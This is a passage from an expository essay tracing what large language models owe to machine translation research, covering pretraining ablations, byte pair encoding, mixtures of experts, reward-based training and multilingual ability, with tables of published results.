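Radford and colleagues cited CoVe but chose next-word prediction for the first GPT. They trained it on books because they wanted long stretches of continuous text. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn how one sentence leads to another. After 100 passes through the books, GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 per token.

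To find out how much each part of the method contributed, they removed parts and averaged the scores on eight datasets.

| Network | Pretrained on books | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 74.7 |
| LSTM | Yes | 69.1 |
| Transformer | No | 59.9 |

Pretraining raised GPT's score by 14.8 points, and using a Transformer instead of an LSTM raised it by 5.6. These figures are the closest available measurement of how much of GPT's performance came from next-word prediction and how much from the Transformer, which its inventors had tested on translation. They are rough, because the LSTM had only one layer and the effects of pretraining and the network may depend on each other. All the tests were in English, and no version of GPT was pretrained on translation. But the LSTM with pretraining beat the Transformer without it by 9 points, so on these tasks the pretraining text and objective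 mattered more than the network.

The pretrained model could also do some tasks before any fine-tuning. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining, even though the model was not being trained to classify sentiment.

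In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, a model built from the other half of the Transformer, the encoder. The encoder doesn't mask later words, so it can't be trained to predict the next word, which is already in its input. They trained it instead to fill in hidden words in unlabelled text. BERT set new records on eleven tasks. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for GPT, which fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that context from both sides helps.

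BERT is good at analysing a text but cannot easily write one, since it learned to fill gaps using the rest of the sentence. OpenAI kept to next-word prediction and increased the amount of text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2 in 2019. They trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages, and tested it on CoQA, a set of questions about documents. With no fine-tuning and none of CoQA's more than 127,000 training examples, GPT-2 reached an F1 of 55 and matched or beat three of the four baseline systems.

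OpenAI never released WebText. According to *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for OpenWebText2, an open project to rebuild the dataset, OpenAI removed web pages that were not in English. This removed most of the foreign-language text that might have taught GPT-2 to translate, and what little translation the model could do came from text the filter missed. GPT-3, in 2020, kept the same training objective but used a wider mix of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

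The table sets out what each model owed to translation research.

| Model | Training text | Pretraining task | Taken from translation research |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | English-German sentence pairs | Translate | Text, task and network |
| Dai and Le's autoencoder | Reviews and other documents | Reproduce the text | Encoder-decoder network |
| ULMFiT | Wikipedia | Predict the next word | Nothing |
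| ELMo | English sentences | Predict the next word and the previous one | Nothing |
| GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Books, then web pages | Predict the next word | Transformer's decoder, subword tokens |
| BERT | Unlabelled text | Fill in hidden words | Transformer's encoder |

ULMFiT and ELMo are the clearest evidence for the pretraining account. Both used LSTMs without attention, and both beat CoVe, whose encoder was trained on translation. Pretraining on plain text and then adapting the network therefore worked before anyone had combined it with the Transformer. From GPT onward, translation research contributed to the models' architecture and vocabulary, but not to their training text or objective.

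### The comparison repeated with Transformers

The controlled experiments of 2018 used LSTMs, which are no longer used for large models. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), mostly at the University of Helsinki, ran a similar comparison on Transformers in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*. They needed text that could serve both as continuous documents and as sentence pairs, which limited them to United Nations records and film subtitles in six languages. Every model's training data included each document exactly once.

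They trained five small models with the same number of layers. Two were encoder-decoders, one trained to translate and the other to restore damaged text. The other three had a single stack of layers. One learned to predict the next word, another to fill in hidden words as BERT does, and the third to write a sentence and then its translation as one continuous text. The table shows how accurately a classifier trained on each frozen network performed three English tasks.

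| Network | Training task | Parts of speech | Finding names | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Translate | 92.2 | 89.5 | 60.5 |
| Encoder-decoder | Restore damaged text | 78.9 | 82.7 | 48.6 |
| Single stack | Predict the next word | 69.1 | 80.3 | 42.3 |
| Single stack | Write a sentence, then its translation | 63.0 | 79.1 | 38.4 |
| Single stack | Fill in hidden words | 37.9 | 78.8 | 45.6 |

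Among encoder-decoders, pretraining on translation gave the best results on every task in every language. This result is much more favourable to translation than Wang's, and it suggests that translation can be an excellent pretraining task when a network has separate parts for reading and writing. In a decoder-only network, training on sentences with their translations was worse than plain next-word prediction on all three tests. LLM developers use decoder-only networks, so the favourable result does not apply to LLMs.

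Fine-tuning narrowed the gaps. On English parts of speech, the translation model scored 95.98 and the model that filled in hidden words scored 96.00. Li and colleagues trained each model only once and called the evidence tentative. Their models were also tiny by the standards of 2024, and matching the training data limited them to text that had already been translated. The experiment therefore left out the greatest practical advantage of next-word prediction, which is that it can also learn from untranslated text.

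## Subword tokens, very large models and training on human ratings

LLMs and translation systems have more in common than attention and the Transformer's decoder. LLMs split text into pieces of words, many of the largest use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and chatbots learn from people's ratings of their answers. Translation researchers worked on all three techniques between 2015 and 2020, but each also has a history outside translation.

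### Subword tokens

The Montreal attention network of 2014 had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. A larger vocabulary slows a network down and still misses new names and compounds. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, pointed out that translators can often handle a word they have never seen, such as the German "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage" (sewage treatment plant), by translating its parts. Of 100 rare German words they examined, 56 were compounds, 21 names and 6 loanwords.

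To give a network the same ability, Sennrich and colleagues adapted byte pair encoding, a compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. Gage's method repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file with a single unused byte. Their version merges characters instead of bytes, and only within words.

Their sample program starts with a text that contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. It splits each word into characters, adds a dot to mark the end of the word, and counts every pair of neighbours. The pair "e" and "s" occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pairs "s" and "t", and "t" and the dot, also occur 9 times, and the program picks "e" and "s" because it counted that pair first.

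| Merge | Pair | Count | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t ·, w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est ·, w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est·, w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w ·, lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low ·, low e r · |

At the start, the pair "w" and "e" occurred 8 times, more than "l" and "o". Six of those were in "newest", where the first merge joined the "e" to the "s", so the count fell to 2. After ten merges, "newest" and "low" are single tokens, while "widest" is still in three pieces. The word "lowest" never occurs in the text, but the program can write it as "low" and "est·". The only setting is the number of merges, which determines the size of the vocabulary.

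Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on the WMT 2015 English-to-German task. The table gives BLEU scores for groups of eight networks and F1 scores for single words. Rare words are those outside the 50,000 most common.

| Treatment of rare words | BLEU | F1, rare words | F1, words not in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown symbol | 22.8 | 20.4 | 0.0 |
| Look up in a dictionary | 24.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
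| Split into pairs of characters | 25.3 | 40.5 | 30.9 |
| Byte pair encoding, both languages together | 24.7 | 41.8 | 33.6 |

Byte pair encoding did best on rare words, but the dictionary was still better for words the network had never seen. Splitting rare words into pairs of characters, a cruder method, gave the highest BLEU score but could not produce every word in the test, whereas byte pair encoding left almost no unknown symbols. WMT competitors soon adopted byte pair encoding. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) describes using it in every system the team entered.

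Speech researchers had developed a similar method earlier. In 2012 Mike Schuster and Kaisuke Nakajima of Google published WordPiece, which splits Japanese and Korean text into units for voice search. Schuster later worked on Google's first neural translation system, which adopted the method. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), WordPiece chooses the pieces that make the training text most probable under a language model, using a step-by-step procedure similar to Sennrich and colleagues'. It splits "feud" into "fe" and "ud" but keeps "makers" whole. On English to French, a network with 32,000 such pieces scored 38.95 BLEU, against 37.90 with whole words and 38.01 with single characters. The character network also took about five times as long to translate a sentence.

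OpenAI used the translation version of byte pair encoding in its models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2's vocabulary as 50,257 byte pair encoding tokens and cites Sennrich's paper for the method. In *The Unlikely Roots of Large Language Models*, Ng called byte pair encoding the most widely used tokenization algorithm in 2023, and open models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss still use it.

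Subword tokens clearly came to LLMs from machine translation, since the route from Sennrich's paper to GPT is documented. But translation researchers did not invent the merging procedure, and LLM developers could have got an equivalent one from speech recognition.

### Mixtures of experts

In an ordinary network every parameter takes part in processing every token, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much computation. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids this. It contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each token. The output is

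y = G₁(x) E₁(x) + G₂(x) E₂(x) + … + G_n(x) E_n(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G_i(x) is that expert's weight. The gating network scores all the experts, keeps the few highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer keeps two, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and the others get 0. The program doesn't run an expert whose weight is 0, so a developer can add thousands of experts with little extra computation per token.

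Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991, and in 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used them as layers inside a deep network. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google, including Hinton, made the gating sparse and the layers very large. A gating network tends to settle on the same few experts, which then get more training and are chosen even more often. To prevent this, the team added random noise to the gating scores and a penalty for uneven use. In one test without the penalty, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load and the model's perplexity was 39.8. With the penalty, these figures fell to 1.14 and 35.6.

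Shazeer and colleagues tested the layer on next-word prediction and translation because both were known to benefit from very large models. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, their model that used the least computation slightly beat the best earlier result after the same number of passes through the text, with 6 percent of the computation. The one that used the most reached a perplexity of 28.0, against 34.7 for the earlier result. For translation, they added experts to a smaller version of Google's 2016 system. This model scored 1.3 BLEU points higher in French and 1.1 higher in German than the original had before its reinforcement learning stage, with less than half the computation per word.

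The translation models had 8.7 billion parameters. The largest model, with 137 billion, was trained to predict each next word in 100 billion words of news. It did worse than a model with 68 billion parameters, whose perplexity was 39 percent lower than that of an ordinary network using the same amount of computation. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

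Three years later another Google team that included Shazeer put the layer into a Transformer. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a model of 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English. A mixture of experts replaced every second feed-forward network, the small network that processes each token's vector after attention. Each token went to at most two experts. Each expert could take only a limited number of tokens, and a token skipped the layer if both its experts were full. Developers marked in the model's code how to divide a few of the large tables of numbers, and a compiler spread the rest of the work over thousands of processors.

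Training the 600-billion-parameter model took four days on 2,048 of Google's own processors. Increasing the number of parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, increased processor time only from 6 years to 22. An ordinary Transformer with 2.3 billion parameters took 235 years of processor time and translated less well.

Many of the largest open LLMs now use mixture-of-experts layers. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, released the same year, are also mixtures of experts, as are NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, which began to appear at the end of that year.

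Translation was a test for this design, which originated elsewhere. The idea was 26 years old when Google scaled it up in 2017, and the team trained its largest models on next-word prediction. The strongest case for translation's influence is GShard, which showed that the layer worked in a Transformer with well over GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, although GPT-3, unlike GShard, uses all of its parameters for every token.

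### Rewards from a program

During training on next-word prediction, a network is always given the correct preceding words, but when it generates text it has only the words it has already produced. One mistake can therefore lead to others. Training also maximises the probability of the correct next word, while researchers judge the output by another measure, such as BLEU. Och's minimum error rate training had tuned translation systems directly to BLEU, but it could not handle the millions of weights in a neural network. BLEU is not differentiable, so the usual gradient-based training cannot optimise it directly.

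Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a team at Facebook, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The actions are the network's choices of words, and the reward r(y) is the BLEU score of the finished sentence y, or its ROUGE score. Training maximises the average reward over all the sentences the network might write for an input x:

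Σ P(y | x) × r(y)

There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so the program samples one and compares its reward with the expected reward. If the reward is higher than expected, training makes the sentence more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. Suppose the expected reward for translating "la maison bleue" is 0.6. Training would make "the blue house" more probable if it got 0.9, and "the house blue" less probable if it got 0.3.

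A network that starts from random settings would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained their network on next-word prediction first, then gradually switched to rewards, the same order that LLM developers follow. Their method beat the alternatives on translation, summarisation and image captioning when the network chose the most probable word at each step.

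Google tried this on its translation system in 2016. BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences, so the team used a variant called GLEU. It pools the sequences of one to four words, calculates the share of the machine's sequences that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the machine's version, and takes the lower of the two. The earlier example "the green sorceress came late last night" had a BLEU score of 0, but its GLEU is 41 percent because 9 of its 22 sequences match.

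For French, the extra training with reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a group of eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16. But when people rated 500 of the translations from 0 to 6, the average was 4.46 without the extra training and 4.44 with it. The team doubted that the method improved anything except the score, so they left it out of their experiments on the much larger data behind Google Translate. The test was small, but it illustrates the main weakness of automatic rewards, which is that a network can learn to raise its score without producing translations that readers like better.

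The last stage of LLM training rewards answers that a program can check. It is more like the translation work of 2015 and 2016, in which a program also computed the reward, than like learning from people's ratings. This similarity does not show that it came from the translation work.

### Rewards from people

One way around the weakness of BLEU is to have people rate the translations. Rating a translation takes much less time than writing one, and Facebook already let users give its translations one to five stars. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation a "natural candidate" for learning from such ratings. The system writes one translation, gets one score, and never sees a correct version. WMT ran a contest on the same problem that year.

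Nguyen and colleagues simulated the human ratings in their study. They calculated a BLEU score for each sentence, then made it more like a human rating by rounding it to a few grades, adding random variation and skewing it towards harshness or leniency. They based the amount of variation on real judgements of 7,200 WMT sentences. Their method improved the translation system even with realistic noise, but the study did not show that real ratings would work.

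An online shop had tried training on 148,000 real star ratings of translated product titles, with disappointing results that the researchers blamed on unreliable ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then collected a small set of more careful ratings for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another fourteen compared translations in pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the ratings and used its predictions as rewards for the translation system, which gained more than 1 BLEU point from only 800 rated translations.

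Learning a reward from human judgements and then training against it is also the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. But the method had appeared a year earlier, in work on games and robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two video clips of one or two seconds and asked which they preferred. They trained a network to give each clip a reward r, so that

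P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A's reward is one point higher than clip B's, the network predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. The method also trained agents to play several Atari games without access to the scores.

Christiano's paper came out in June 2017, a month before Nguyen's, and cites no work on translation. Both teams used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2016. Kreutzer and colleagues cited Christiano's paper in 2018, so by then work on games could have influenced work on translation.

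OpenAI then moved the method to text. Ziegler and colleagues, a team that included Christiano, had people choose the best of four continuations written by GPT-2. They trained a reward model on the choices and trained GPT-2 to maximise

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability of the response y under the model in training, and ρ(y | x) is its probability under the original model. The second term keeps the model from producing strange text that scores well. If training makes a response 100 times more probable, the penalty is 4.6 × β. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86 percent of the time. On summaries, the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences, possibly because its raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

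For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their raters more closely and used larger models. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, while a model ten times the size, trained only on examples, was preferred 43 percent of the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same steps to requests of every kind and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The training made the model worse at some tasks, including translating French into English, and the team largely reversed this by mixing in next-word prediction.

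These papers credit translation, but not as the main source. Ziegler and colleagues cite Ranzato's paper, Google's 2016 system, and work by Nguyen and by Kreutzer as earlier uses of reinforcement learning on language. They say they followed Christiano in asking for comparisons and took the penalty term from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. Ouyang and colleagues write that the method was "originally developed" for simple robots and Atari games, and that earlier work on dialogue, translation and several other tasks influenced its use on summaries.

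Stiennon and colleagues cite two papers for human feedback in translation, but neither shows a system learning successfully from human ratings. In the study of the online shop, learning from star ratings failed, and the researchers turned to signals from users' searches. The other paper, published by Bahdanau and colleagues in 2016, used only simulated rewards, as Kreutzer and colleagues note. But Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2016 paper, later worked on summarization at OpenAI and was one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, so some experience of reinforcement learning on translation reached OpenAI directly.

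The form of the feedback also suggests that the method used in chatbots came from work on games. Kreutzer and colleagues found that star ratings, once adjusted for each rater's strictness, were slightly more reliable than comparisons and easier for a network to learn from. OpenAI used comparisons and rankings, as Christiano had. Training on human ratings is best described as a parallel invention. Translation researchers tried much the same idea at about the same time, but the version in chatbots came from work on games and robots, by way of summarisation.

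## Many languages: parallel text, monolingual text and accidental translations

LLMs can hold a conversation in dozens of languages and translate between them. Yamada counts handling many languages among the abilities researchers tested in translation. The ability could come from the methods of translation research, from translated sentences in the training text, or only from large amounts of ordinary text in each language. The most direct evidence is an experiment in which Google researchers deleted translations from a language model's training text and measured how much worse it translated.

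### One translation system for many languages

Early neural translation systems each translated one language into one other. Google supported more than 100 languages by 2016, so covering every direction separately would have taken about 10,000 systems. Even translating only to and from English would have taken about 200. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a single network on many language pairs at once. They kept the design of Google's existing system and gave all the languages one shared vocabulary of word pieces. They added only a marker at the start of each source sentence to indicate the target language, and did not mark the source language. With the marker for Spanish, the correct output for "Hello, how are you?" was "Hola, ¿cómo estás?"

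One network with 255 million parameters translated in 12 directions, between English and six other languages. Its BLEU scores were on average 5.6 percent lower than those of 12 separate systems with 3 billion parameters in total. A network with 650 million parameters reduced the gap to 2.5 percent.

A multilingual network could also translate in directions missing from its training data, which researchers call zero-shot translation. Johnson and colleagues tested this on Portuguese to Spanish.

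| System | BLEU, Portuguese to Spanish |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based systems, through English | 28.99 |
| Neural systems, through English | 30.91 |
| Neural system trained on Portuguese-Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Multilingual, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Multilingual, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| The same, plus a small set of Portuguese-Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

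The better zero-shot score was about six points below the score for translating into English first. The gap closed after adding Portuguese-Spanish pairs, about a tenth as many as the direct system used. Zero-shot translation worked much less well between unrelated languages. From Spanish to Japanese it scored 9.14, compared with 18.00 for translating through English.

Weaver had imagined speakers of different languages going down to a shared basement to talk. Johnson and colleagues looked for a similar shared representation by plotting the vectors that attention passed to the decoder for 74 sentences, each with an English, a Japanese and a Korean version. The vectors grouped by meaning, whichever languages the network was translating between. In a network for Portuguese, English and Spanish, the languages shared a representation only in part. Many of the zero-shot translations formed a separate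 cluster and tended to have lower BLEU scores.

The language marker resembles an instruction to a chatbot because it is part of the input text and specifies which task a general network should perform. Translation researchers had already used such markers to make a translation more polite or to choose between the active and passive voice. But a marker is a single vocabulary entry, and the network learns its meaning only from training pairs that contain it. A user can't combine markers to make a request that doesn't appear in the training data.

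In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues took the idea of writing tasks as text from a 2018 paper by McCann and colleagues, who had trained one network to do ten tasks, including translation. For translation, the network read an instruction in ordinary words, such as "translate to french", followed by the English sentence. The Google marker was an earlier, narrower version of the same idea.

### How languages align without paired text

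Google released a multilingual version of BERT soon after the original. It learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles in 104 languages, without being given paired translations or told which language it was reading. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned it on a task in one language and tested it on the same task in another. After training on Urdu sentences with labelled parts of speech, it labelled Hindi words with 91 percent accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. Accuracy was 87 percent from English to Bulgarian, but only 49 percent from English to Japanese. Pires and colleagues thought word order might explain the gap, as Japanese puts the verb last.

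They also tried to translate with the network's vectors alone. For 5,000 English sentences and their German translations, they averaged the word vectors in each sentence and calculated the average difference between the two languages.

d = (1/5000) × Σ (v_German − v_English)

They then added d to the vector of each English sentence and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time. The network had therefore placed German and English sentences in similar arrangements, some distance apart.

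Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, compared this kind of training with training on parallel text. They used XNLI, a test of whether systems can tell if one sentence follows from another in 15 languages. Systems train on the English examples only. Their model, XLM, learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text and reached an average accuracy of 71.5 percent. The best earlier system, trained on 223 million sentence pairs, scored 70.2 percent. The comparison favours XLM somewhat, because Lample and Conneau fine-tuned their whole network while the earlier system kept its sentence vectors fixed.

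Adding parallel text still helped. In a second version of XLM, the program joined a sentence to its translation and hid words in both. If "blue" is missing from "the blue house", the network can infer it from "la maison bleue". Accuracy rose to 75.1 percent overall, and by about four points in Swahili and Urdu, for which there is less text. XLM also drew on translation research. Lample had worked on translation without parallel text, and the XLM paper calls Google's multilingual system probably the most successful earlier approach to representing several languages in one network.

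Pires and colleagues guessed that languages align because they share some word pieces, such as numbers and web addresses, which pull the vectors of neighbouring words together. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an invented language. The researchers replaced every character in the English Wikipedia with one that no other text contained. This "Fake-English" kept the grammar and word frequencies of English but shared no word pieces with any other language. They trained small versions of BERT on pairs of languages and measured their accuracy on XNLI, where guessing scores about 33 percent. The last two columns show the results when they also damaged the pretraining text, first by shuffling the words in each sentence and then by replacing the target language's sentences with random words in their usual proportions.

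| Tested in | English | Fake-English | Fake-English, words shuffled | Fake-English, word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |

Removing all shared word pieces lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Shuffling lowered it much more, but the network could still carry over some of what it had learned, because shuffling preserved which words occur together. With word frequencies alone, accuracy fell almost to chance.

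The Fake-English results also show that alignment does not depend on accidental translations. Wikipedia articles sometimes quote a foreign phrase next to its translation, but the conversion changed every character of the English collection, including any Spanish in it, so no article could contain a Fake-English phrase beside a real Spanish one.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, reached a similar result by another method and found that the languages have to share part of the network. They gave each language its own copy of some lower layers in an eight-layer network. Accuracy on Chinese XNLI fell from 68.3 percent to 63.1 percent when the first three layers were separate, and to 37.4 percent when the first six were. They also trained BERT models on single languages, with no shared parameters, and found that a simple linear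 mapping could align the models' vectors.

This suggests that the alignment comes from the languages themselves. In any language, the word for "dog" tends to appear near the words for "bark" and "owner", so networks trained on different languages learn similarly arranged vectors. Wu and colleagues proposed that a network shared between languages aligns these arrangements because doing so saves capacity. The overlap in subjects between Wikipedias in different languages seems to matter little, since average XNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when Wu and colleagues paired the English Wikipedia with general web pages in the other language.

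These experiments are good evidence that a model can become multilingual without parallel text. However, they used encoders and tested them mostly on labelling and classification. Translating also requires a model to write fluently in the second language and to recognise a request for translation.

### Translation by GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had tried to keep foreign languages out of GPT-2's training text, and Radford and colleagues were surprised that the model could translate at all. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025 percent. Earlier work on translation without parallel text had typically used about 500 times as much French. To get a translation, the researchers gave the model a prompt with some English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then the English sentence to be translated and a final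 equals sign.

GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically made dictionary. From French to English, it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without parallel text. These are poor scores, but GPT-2 apparently learned from the very small amount of French in its training data. Some of that French came with a translation, as in a news story that quoted a Canadian election candidate in French and then gave the meaning in English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, attributes the model's range to "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks" in web text.

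GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, and its training text included more foreign-language pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports GPT-3's BLEU scores with different numbers of example translations in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | English to French | French to English | English to Romanian | Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 21.2 | 14.1 | 19.9 |
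| 1 | 28.3 | 33.7 | 20.6 | 38.6 |
| 64 | 32.6 | 39.2 | 21.0 | 39.5 |

One example almost doubled the score from Romanian to English, probably by making clear what the model was supposed to do, since a single example can't teach it much Romanian. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) supports this explanation. It used GPT-3's own translations as the examples instead of human ones, and the score from French to English still rose from 25.5 to 31.8.

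GPT-3 translated much better into English than out of it, because most of its training text was English. It scored 32.6 BLEU from English to French, close to the 33.30 reported for Moses in 2014 and about nine points below the large Transformer of 2017, though scoring details vary between papers.

### Hidden translations in PaLM's training text

GPT-2's training text contained only a few accidental translations, but nobody knew how many the training text of larger models contained. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted them for PaLM, a decoder-only Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its 780 billion training tokens came from social media conversations, web pages, books, Wikipedia, news and code. Google had not deliberately included translations.

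Briakou and colleagues divided the text into documents, or pieces of documents, of up to 2,048 tokens. A program labelled the language of each token and picked out the pieces that contained a stretch of English and a stretch of any of 44 other languages. These bilingual pieces made up 1.4 percent of the total.

They then read 100 of the pieces in English and French. Five were errors by the program. In 55, the English and French passages were not translations of each other. Some of these were conversations that switched between languages, some cited foreign names or titles, and some were web pages with unrelated passages in two languages. Another 20 contained translations, and the last 20 had text that was related in meaning but not translated, such as a summary or paraphrase.

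To count translations throughout the text, a program converted every sentence in the bilingual pieces into a vector, using a network that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. It matched each sentence in a piece's less common language with the nearest one in the other language, and kept the pair if their vectors were close enough. The program found at least one translated pair in 0.34 percent of all pieces, and more than 30 million pairs in total. PaLM's training text therefore accidentally included a parallel corpus, spread over 44 languages, of roughly the size used for the 2017 English-to-French Transformer. Languages with more monolingual text also had more translations (a correlation of 0.94).

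The accidental pairs were good. A translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from WMT.

The pairs also contained something like Google's language markers. Web pages often introduce a translation with the name of the language and a colon, as in "French:", and researchers had been using the same format to prompt LLMs. Other pages used the language's own name, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to native names in PaLM's prompts, with no example translations, the quality of translations from English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the gain came because PaLM wrote in the correct language more often, for 97 percent of sentences instead of 69 percent. With five examples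 in the prompt, the choice of name made no difference.

To measure how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained new decoder-only models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They sorted the training text into English (84.4 percent), other languages (14.1 percent), bilingual text without translations (1.0 percent) and text with translations (0.5 percent). They removed these groups one at a time, starting with the translations, and replaced them with text from the remaining groups so that every model trained on the same amount. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

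| Training text | 1 billion, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text of any kind | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 25.9 |

For every group of languages, the last two rows in the paper show the same scores when the prompt has five examples, so one set is probably a misprint.

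Removing the translated passages, which made up half a percent of the training text, cut the small model's score without examples by more than half. The larger model lost much less, 1.8 of its 24.0 points without examples and 3.0 of 30.4 with five. Removing the ordinary foreign-language text as well lowered the larger model's score without examples by about 5 points, more than removing the translations had. But there was far more of that text, so a translated passage contributed more on average than an ordinary passage of the same length.

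Saphra and colleagues had attributed multilingual ability to the foreign-language text found in any large corpus, while Yamada had stressed parallel collections. In Briakou and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of text contributed. Removing translations from the training text did less damage to the larger model, and the trend suggests that it would do still less to a 540-billion-parameter model. However, they tested no model above 8 billion parameters and thought that their larger one was probably under-trained.

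Their deletions were also incomplete because the program could not find translated phrases shorter than a sentence, pairs that did not include English, or a book and its translation stored as separate documents. The "English only" text contained some foreign text that the language detector had missed, which helps explain how a supposedly English model could score 17.3. It scored this well only for languages in the Latin script.

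Even so, the experiment shows that text classed as monolingual can contain millions of translations. PaLM learned partly from translators' work, even though it was trained to predict the next word.

### LLMs and dedicated translation systems

Developers can also add parallel text on purpose. Yamada reports that Lin, Martins and Schütze (2025) varied the quality and quantity of this text, the training objective and the size of the model, and found that filtering out bad translations mattered most. Their finding that small amounts can help is consistent with the outsized effect of PaLM's accidental translations.

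Early comparisons between LLMs and dedicated translation systems gave mixed results. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) compared three of OpenAI's models with the best systems from WMT's 2022 contest. The GPT models scored consistently lower on BLEU and chrF, but not on two newer measures based on neural networks. BLEU penalizes wording that differs from the reference translator's, which may explain part of the difference.

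The 2025 survey *Machine Translation in the Era of Large Language Models* cites a study in which GPT-4 beat NLLB, a dedicated translation system for over 200 languages, in 40 percent of translation directions. GPT-4 still trailed Google Translate, especially in languages with little text. The survey concluded that specialised systems gave the best quality for particular language pairs, but it based this on models that were already old.

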